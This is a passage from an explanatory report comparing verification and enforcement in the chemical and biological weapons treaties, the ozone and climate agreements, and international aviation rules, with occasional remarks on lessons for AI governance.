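Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 chemicals have modest commercial uses, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large amounts. Members first changed the lists in 2019, after someone used a novichok against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Novichoks, a type of nerve agent, were already illegal as weapons under the general-purpose ban, but because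 they were not on the lists, nobody had to declare them.

Each government collects figures from its chemical companies and declares them to the OPCW every year. The OPCW then picks plants to visit, usually giving them a few days' notice. Inspectors compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 production. They also visit plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because some could switch products. About 5,000 sites are open to inspection. At 240 visits a year, inspectors would visit an average site about once in twenty years, though they go more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

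These visits cover only declared sites, but a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country cannot refuse, although it may conceal equipment or documents unrelated to the treaty. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim to be innocent. The accused country could also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, but neither the United States nor Ukraine requested an inspection in Russia. Ukraine instead asked the OPCW to analyse samples from the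 front, and the OPCW's laboratories found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but governments that cheat have less reason to fear one after almost thirty years without any.

### What the inspectors achieved

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian and American. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction, which took far longer than planned, partly because people living near the American depots opposed burning the weapons. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared arsenal of weapons of mass destruction under international inspection.

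The total leaves out whatever governments did not declare. The Salisbury attack came less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. The total also excludes the munitions that Japanese forces left in China in 1945. In November, China complained that Japan, which has a duty to destroy them, has missed its deadlines, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

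Syria tested the inspectors much harder. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed a deal, and within weeks Syria joined the treaty. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and while the civil war continued, foreign ships carried the most dangerous of them away for destruction. The OPCW won the 2013 Nobel Peace Prize.

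But Syrian forces used chlorine from 2014 and sarin again in 2017. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because countries need it to clean drinking water, so the OPCW could not have taken it away. In the case of sarin, the declaration system failed. OPCW experts found traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared and questioned its government about the gaps for a decade, but could not force it to reveal what was missing.

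At first the OPCW could establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A separate investigation, run jointly with the UN, named those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Britain and its allies then took the question to a special meeting of the treaty's members, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the attackers. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018, and the Islamic State group for another. In 2021 the members imposed a mild penalty on Syria for repeatedly gassing civilians, suspending its voting rights.

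After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian government invited the inspectors in. They had a list of more than a hundred suspected sites but soon ran short of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, about €21 million, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff in November that operations would pause in December, and the destruction of munitions in Syria may have to stop. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has also halted its own funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

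The OPCW had little money to spare. Its members had kept its budget flat for years while prices rose, a policy it called unsustainable (OPCW, 2025). They agreed to an increase only for 2024 and 2025.

### The collapse of 2001

In 1991 the biological treaty's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The group studied 21 measures and reported in 1993 that some of them would strengthen the treaty. Formal talks on a verification protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages. It would require countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random, and members could ask it to investigate a suspicious laboratory or outbreak.

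On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that his government would not support the draft, even with changes. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and members then settled for annual discussions.

Mahley's main objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. IAEA-style accounting is hard to apply to biology because, as Guthrie explains, living organisms reproduce and die. A small sample can become a large stock, and a cheat can destroy it before inspectors arrive. A weapons laboratory could be small and use the same equipment as a hospital or a brewery. American officials feared that a clean report would give other countries false confidence.

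Supporters of the protocol replied that visits do not depend on weighing material. Most OPCW inspections also test whether a plant matches its declaration, and it would have been hard to make a programme on the Soviet scale pass that test. British and American experts who toured Biopreparat sites in 1991 left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. In Iraq, UN inspectors became suspicious in the mid-1990s because the country had imported far more culture medium than its hospitals could use.

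Both examples have limits, because Pasechnik had told the British what to look for and the Security Council had given the inspectors in Iraq sweeping powers. The protocol's random visits would have been much weaker, since the host would have had two weeks' notice and decided how much the visitors saw. Critics of the United States pointed out that it rejected the draft as too weak after its own negotiators had pushed for weak visits.

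Drug companies feared instead that visitors would learn their production methods or take valuable strains. The chemical industry had faced a similar problem, but its American trade association helped to design the inspections and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several countries held trial visits to biological sites in the 1990s and reported that the hosts could protect their secrets. American drug makers were not persuaded, and they had more at stake than most chemical firms, because a single microbe strain can account for much of a product's value.

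The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence work, since a list of the germs it was studying might show an enemy where its defences were weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that some arms-control experts thought came close to breaking the treaty. Those experts saw this as a reason for more openness.

A few weeks later someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Random visits would hardly have stopped one man with legal access to anthrax, but the protocol was meant to uncover government weapons programmes, while national laws and laboratory security deal with individuals.

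The technical argument is therefore strong against copying nuclear accounting but weaker against declarations and visits. How much assurance such visits would bring is partly a political question. Guthrie observes that doubling spending on verification does not double confidence in compliance, so governments have to decide how much is enough. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the last stage of the talks, recalls that governments still disagreed on many fundamental points of the draft, so the United States was not the only obstacle in 2001.

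### The second attempt

Meyer now chairs a working group that the treaty's members set up in 2022. According to a United Nations transcript, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that year's review conference, said its main achievement was breaking a "21-year-old deadlock" over verification. The group covers seven topics and works by consensus. It must report to the next review conference, in 2027.

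The draft report would set up another working group, open to all members, to examine possible verification measures, including legally binding ones, but it would not create inspections. It would also create two permanent bodies, one to review science and technology and the other to help countries with peaceful biology. Governments that worry most about new weapons want the scientific review, while many developing countries want help and easier access to technology, so neither body is likely to be created without the other.

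CBW Events (2025), Guthrie's reporting service, found that the group had agreed on about half of its text by December 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) put the figure at 93.5% after the August 2026 session, counting passages that delegates had accepted only informally. Delegates had by then settled almost all the points on what the verification talks would cover. But no member is committed to any passage until all members accept the whole report.

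The remaining disputes are old and difficult. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether to sell (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Delegates also disagree about whether the new bodies should need consensus to make decisions.

Iran and Russia raised objections at several recent sessions. Russian objections have also limited the treaty's annual meetings to procedural matters since 2022. In December 2025 members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and a meeting planned for three days closed on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none openly backed Russia, CBW Events reported.

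The American position has become less clear. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI verification system. Eleven months later, American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. They also opposed letting donors that are not member states, such as the European Union, pay into the fund for peaceful cooperation, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

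The treaty's members discussed synthetic biology well before they discussed AI. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch, and at later review conferences members considered what such work meant for the ban. In August 2026 Meyer opened the session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that governments might fail to keep up with such abilities, and also noted their promise for medicine.

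A weapon designed with AI is already illegal under Article I, so members do not need to amend the ban. Several delegations have asked for the new text to stay "technology-agnostic", because any list of worrying techniques would soon be out of date. The treaty lacks a regular way for members to learn what has become possible, whereas the OPCW has had a scientific advisory board since the 1990s. Under the draft report, independent experts would review developments in biology for a group of all member states, and the group would report every year.

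The working group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish the report. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be a better place to work on investigations and scientific advice. The Protocol bans only the use of biological weapons, but it has no clause on sharing technology for delegates to argue about.

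## The ozone and climate treaties

In 1987 governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Countries have since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the ozone treaties. In 1992 governments adopted a UN convention on climate change, but the world now emits over 50% more greenhouse gas each year than it did in 1990.

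Ozone depletion and climate change have the same basic structure. A tonne of CFCs or carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country releases it, so every country benefits from other countries' cuts but bears the whole cost of its own.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there would break the gases apart and free chlorine, which destroys ozone. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, but it committed them only to research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1999 and to freeze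 their consumption of halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers.

"Consumption" has a special meaning in the protocol:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments first multiply each quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, exports 300 tonnes of it, and imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113, whose potential is 0.8. Its consumption is 1,000 + (200 × 0.8) − 300 = 860 weighted tonnes. It can meet its limit by cutting whichever CFC is cheapest to replace.

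Under this definition, governments do not have to measure leaks from millions of refrigerators. They need figures only from a small number of chemical factories and from customs offices. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that imports and exports require a licence.

The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice. They used this procedure in 1990 to require that the original CFCs be phased out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection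 of the Ozone Layer* explains.

Three expert panels advise the parties on ozone science, on the effects of ultraviolet light, and on technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, so it can tell governments which uses already have a replacement. The science panel publishes a full assessment about every four years. A timetable for the 2026 edition from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, included several drafts, an outside review in April and a week in Geneva in July to settle the summary. Scientists decide the wording without negotiation by governments.

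The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force in 1989, and later had to ban exports to them. The consumption formula reinforced the export ban. A country could not subtract exports to non-parties from its consumption after 1992, so those sales would have counted against its own limit, according to the treaty text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette. A non-party could be exempted from the trade bans if it proved that it was meeting the protocol's limits. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its CFCs largely to avoid these restrictions.

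China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected to make many more refrigerators and argued that rich countries had caused the damage. In London in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Seven industrial and seven developing countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, of which $360 million is new money. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million.

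### Mostafa Tolba's part

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) from 1975 to 1992. In early 1987 the United States wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs, while the European Community, whose companies exported a lot of them, would accept little more than a freeze. Each side cited different computer models. That April UNEP brought the modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to run the same scenarios. The modellers agreed that a freeze would still allow serious ozone loss.

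Tolba then went to the negotiating session in Geneva and told delegates that they could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to wait. He met the heads of a few key delegations privately, without their large teams, and gave them his own draft schedule of cuts. The final treaty grew out of those talks. He used the same approach in 1990 to settle the terms of the fund.

Tolba had no vote and no money to offer. His influence came from expertise and a position above the rival camps, the sources that Barnett and Finnemore describe. He was also pushing in the same direction as the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, and he probably could not have won deep cuts against American opposition.

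### Why countries joined

The economist Scott Barrett has used simple games to show why environmental treaties often attract few members, or many members who promise little. In a game with 100 identical countries, cutting pollution might cost a country 10 and give every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all 100 cut, each gains 300 − 10 = 290. But a country acting alone would lose 10 − 3 = 7, so it does nothing.

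Now suppose that some countries form a coalition and do what is best for the group. With three members, each cut is worth 3 × 3 = 9 to the group, less than its cost of 10, so the group doesn't cut. With four members, each cut is worth 12, so all four cut, and each ends up with 12 − 10 = 2. None of them wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the leaver would get nothing. A fifth country won't join, because it would get 15 − 10 = 5 as a member and already gets 12 as an outsider. The coalition is stable only at four members, and the other 96 countries go on polluting.

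Trade restrictions change this result. Suppose each outsider loses 0.1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. Joining still costs a country 10 and brings it a benefit of 3, a net loss of 7, but it now also ends the trade loss. If 50 countries have joined, the trade loss is only 5, so outsiders stay out. Once more than 70 have joined, the trade loss exceeds 7 and every remaining outsider does better by joining. If all 100 have joined, a country that left would save 7 but lose 9.9 in trade.

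The difficulty is getting past 70. The Montreal negotiators dealt with a similar problem by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so that early members could be sure they would not be alone. Payments also help. In the example, a payment of just over 7 would persuade any single outsider to join.

The example assumes that members will refuse to trade, even though this may hurt them too. Barrett considered the threat believable for CFCs because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, CFC factories could have moved to non-parties and undersold everyone else. The ban's effect is harder to judge. The protocol has been universally ratified, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes, so the parties rarely had to enforce the ban. Most developing countries also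 joined after the fund existed, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the threat from that of the payment.

### The CFC-11 test

The protocol relies on governments to report their own figures and has no international factory inspectors. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had declared almost no production since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

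In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China denied that illegal production was widespread but raided factories and tightened its controls. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

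Scientists could detect the cheating because CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades. They could locate the source of much of the increase in emissions because two stations happened to be downwind, but nobody has traced the rest. Large parts of Africa, Asia and South America still have no suitable station. In November 2026 the parties discussed building some but could not agree on the terms for host countries. The existing network is also getting smaller, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

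A similar discrepancy between atmospheric measurements and what countries report remains unresolved for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. The parties responded in November by asking for more analysis and encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

Ozone-depleting chemicals can also escape without anyone breaking the treaty, because it exempts those that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Feedstock use has grown and about 3.6% of the material escapes, whereas negotiators assumed that use would decline and only 0.5% would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Reimann and colleagues calculate that if this continues, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years later than expected.

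The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that keeps the Antarctic air cold. The hole would have been roughly a tenth to a fifth larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

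### How the climate panel works

UNEP and the WMO set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, a year after governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, which decide the outline of each report and nominate authors. An elected bureau of scientists then chooses among the nominees. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of warming, and ways to reduce emissions.

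The authors, who are unpaid, review the published research and write a first draft for outside experts to criticise. Experts and governments comment on the second draft, and the authors must answer every comment. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 papers and received about 78,000 comments. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

At the end of an IPCC assessment, government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. In Madrid in 1995, delegates and authors spent hours debating which adjective should describe the human influence on the climate. They settled on "discernible", over the objections of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. In 2014 delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts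 stayed in the full report.

Line-by-line approval makes the summary more cautious and lets governments remove politically awkward findings. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. The UN's new scientific panel on AI draws partly on this model.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the talks that led to the climate convention. Its findings have since become much firmer, but they have not led to emissions cuts on the scale it describes. Ozone negotiators also had a technology panel that could tell them which factories could stop using ozone-depleting chemicals and by when. The IPCC must avoid recommending policies, and the changes it assesses would affect almost every part of the economy.

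### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries binding limits, as the Montreal Protocol had. Their emissions between 2008 and 2012 were to average about 5% below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no limits, not even delayed ones. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

A country that missed its Kyoto target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But countries could avoid this by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving the treaty. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying credits from abroad. Much of their combined reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990, before the treaty existed.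 World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach by letting each government choose its own pledge. Governments are legally obliged to submit a new pledge every five years and to report on their progress, but not to achieve what they promised. Each pledge should go further than the last. The negotiators hoped that regular comparison would embarrass governments into doing more.

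| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets a country's limit | All parties together | All parties together | Each country for itself |
| Developing countries | Limits after a delay, with funding | No limits | Their own pledges |
| How limits tighten | By a decision that binds all parties | By an amendment that each state must ratify | By new pledges every five years |
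| Trade with outsiders | Ban on the controlled chemicals | No restriction | No restriction |

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, as Barrett's reasoning would predict for a treaty that requires little of its members. Their pledges fall far short of the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP put 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, with each gas weighted by its warming effect, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even if governments keep all their promises, emissions will fall by only 11–15% by 2035. UNEP now considers a temporary overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable, and a 45% cut would be needed to return to that level by 2100.

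Growth in emissions has slowed, however, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, partly because the war in Iran has reduced oil use. Total carbon dioxide emissions will still rise because of peat fires and forest loss.

It is unclear how much the Paris Agreement has reduced expected warming. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft by the chairs of the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya (COP31), says that expected warming has dropped from over 4°C in some projections before Paris to around 2.6°C under current pledges. But some of the older projections assumed a growth in coal that might never have happened. Solar panels also became cheap largely through German subsidies and Chinese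 mass production, both of which began before 2015. In a summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but some governments would have adopted such policies without the agreement.

The conference did not adopt the chairs' draft. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it did not clearly call for less use of fossil fuels. Climate conferences decide by consensus because governments have never agreed on a voting rule, so they cannot decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, as parties to the Montreal Protocol can.

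The United States sent no official delegation to COP31 in Antalya. It left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that American lawmakers and governors who attended anyway promised that the country would return.

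### Were cheap substitutes the reason?

The Montreal Protocol itself helped make CFCs cheap and easy to replace, which people often give as the reason for the difference between the treaties. In 1987 CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, but not in refrigerators, foam or the solvents that cleaned circuit boards. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it expected no further regulation. In 1986 it said it could have them in about five years if there was a market, and the protocol created that market. Electronics companies then found that they could clean many circuit boards with water, or avoid the need to clean them, and some saved money.

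The phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil, supports the usual explanation better. Methyl bromide came under the same protocol, with the same fund and a similar trade ban, yet its substitutes were worse and its phase-out was slower. Industrial countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers had no equally good replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions until 2016.

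The United States also had strong reasons of its own to give up CFCs. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts agreed in Montreal would cost the country $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. On these figures the United States gained far more from its own cuts than it paid, unlike the countries in Barrett's example, which each pay 10 to gain 3. American studies of Kyoto around 2000 generally found that it would cost the country more than the country would gain. Newer estimates of climate damage are much higher, so the result may be different today.

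Fossil fuels are also a much larger part of the economy than CFCs were. They supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on them for most of their income. A company that made CFCs could sell the replacement, often at a higher price, but a country with oilfields has no such option. Solar and wind power are now often the cheapest source of new electricity, but they have not yet caused a lasting fall in emissions. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles are together meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand. Fossil fuels still supply the rest, and existing power stations and steelworks keep running.

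A trade ban like Montreal's would be hard to apply to carbon. Customs officers can recognise a cylinder of CFCs, but almost every product takes some fossil energy to make. The ozone negotiators considered banning goods made *with* CFCs, such as electronics, but decided that even this was impractical. The European Union has begun to apply a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other materials whose emissions are large and fairly easy to calculate.

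Governments have had more success with one group of greenhouse gases, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do little harm to ozone but warm the climate strongly. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to reduce them, using the protocol's existing formula, panels and fund. WMO counts 164 ratifications of the Kigali Amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The amendment's ban on trade with non-parties does not start until 2033, so these countries joined before they would have faced any trade penalty for staying out.

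## The rules of civil aviation and the internet

A country that neglects the rules of civil aviation can lose its international flights, a larger loss than the trade in a few chemicals that a country risked by staying outside the Montreal Protocol. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the aviation rules, and governments enforce them on each other. The internet needs common rules too, but engineers and companies wrote most of them, and some governments have been asking for a larger role for more than twenty years.

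### The Chicago Convention

In November 1944, delegates from 52 states met in Chicago to plan for civil aviation after the war. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international authority to own and run the main long-distance air services, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would soon propose for uranium mines. The United States preferred open competition, and Britain wanted an international body to share out the routes. The delegates could not settle these commercial questions, so they gave the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strong technical powers but very little say over routes and fares.

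The treaty they signed, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Under Article 6, a foreign airline needs permission for any scheduled service, and governments usually exchange these permissions bilaterally. Article 33 gives governments a reason to follow ICAO's rules. A state must accept another state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Otherwise, an airline might have to license its pilots and certify its aircraft again in every country it served.

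### How a standard reaches an aircraft

ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, which are drafted by expert panels. Governments nominate many of the panel members, and professional bodies such as the air traffic controllers' federation nominate others, as IFATCA's *Making SARPs* explains. A 19-member Air Navigation Commission reviews each draft, ICAO asks all its members for comments, and the 36-state Council adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. ICAO says the process usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption.

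Under Article 90, the new standard then takes effect unless a majority of all 193 members (at least 97) object. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard can opt out under Article 38, but it must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO tells the other members. A state that does nothing is therefore expected to comply, whereas an ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions.

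ICAO developed its standard on tracking airliners after Malaysia Airlines flight 370 vanished on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Searchers did not know which ocean to look in. ICAO called a special meeting that May. A working group proposed that airlines should know the position of a large aircraft over the ocean at least every 15 minutes. A safety conference of member states backed the proposal in February 2015, and the ICAO Council adopted it that November. The European Union wrote the requirement into its own law a month later. Airlines had until late 2018 to comply, and many did so by setting the satellite equipment already on their long-haul jets to report more often.

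An airliner covers about 225 km in 15 minutes, which still leaves a large area to search. In 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, requiring new large aircraft in distress to transmit their position automatically every minute. This one needed new equipment. ICAO postponed its start from 2021 to 2025.

Governments do not always make their airlines comply with the standards ICAO adopts in Montreal. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that a third of states had not ensured that their airlines had proper systems for controlling flights, including tracking. States must also notify ICAO of differences between their own rules and its standards, but only just over 60% of audited states had an effective way of identifying and reporting them, and 80% had trouble publishing the important ones where pilots and airlines would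 look.

### Audits and closed airspace

ICAO began its present audit programme in 1999, after accidents had risen in the late 1980s and 1990s. It audits governments, not airlines. Auditors work through a list of questions, 790 in the 2020 edition, on such matters as whether a country has an aviation law, enough trained inspectors and an independent accident investigator. The score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

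If 700 questions apply to a country and it satisfies 490 of them, it scores 70%. The world average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Governments have improved their laws and staffing much more than their follow-up on known safety problems. The score for qualified technical staff rose by almost 15 points in that decade, while the score for resolving those problems rose by only two. Among states that ICAO audited more than once, 50 results rose and 39 fell.

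If a government lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, auditors record a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot fine the government or ground its aircraft, but it sends the technical details to every other member, and they can close their airspace to those aircraft.

In 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers after ICAO's auditors found that the Thai authorities had not properly checked the airlines they licensed. The United States, which has run its own assessments of foreign regulators since 1992, then barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand reorganised its regulator and made its airlines qualify again, and ICAO lifted its safety concern in October 2017. The American restriction lasted until 2025.

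The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. In June 2026 it contained 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). Six were banned solely for their own failings, while 126 came from 16 countries whose regulators the European Commission considers inadequate. A well-run airline can therefore be barred from the European market because its government has too few inspectors. That month the Commission took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list after twenty years. Kyrgyzstan had recently suspended the certificates of five carriers to get the ban lifted, ch-aviation (2026) reported.

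The other 22 airlines on the list are Russian. After Western sanctions ended the leases on hundreds of their aircraft in 2022, Russia registered the planes while they were still registered in Bermuda and Ireland, which Article 18 forbids. ICAO recorded a safety concern and the EU banned the airlines, but they kept flying the aircraft inside Russia. Closing airspace puts pressure on a government only if it wants access, and a government already under sanctions has less to lose.

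Some proposals for AI would copy this arrangement. An international body would certify each country's oversight, and other countries would restrict trade with any country that failed certification.

### How much safer flying has become

The chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die on it fell from 1 in 350,000 in the decade from 1968 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT (MIT News, *Study*).

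Accident figures vary widely from year to year. ICAO counted 85 accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, down from 95 in 2024, and fatal accidents fell from ten to four. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one crash killed 260 people. IATA (2026), the airlines' association, uses different definitions and counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal.

It is hard to say how much ICAO contributed to the long fall in risk. Barnett mentions collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of the American regulator and accident investigators. ICAO's audit report compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number expected if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued. But the risk was already falling, so the difference may include progress that would have happened without the audits. Barnett's figures show that the risk fell almost fourfold in the two decades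 before the audits began and about sixfold in the two decades after. The faster fall is consistent with some benefit from the audits, but equally with better cockpit warning systems.

ICAO has also reported that countries with higher audit scores have fewer accidents. Richer countries tend to have both good regulators and newer aircraft, so this correlation is weak evidence that better regulation prevents accidents. Better, though less direct, evidence for ICAO is that once its standards require a device, airlines everywhere have to fit it, including those whose governments would not have thought to require it. Yet in 2018–2022 the death risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was still 36.5 times that in the safest group. The same standards apply to both groups, so much seems to depend on how each government implements them.

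### The ITU, radio and the telephone

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is older than the UN. Governments founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks and added telephones to its remit twenty years later.

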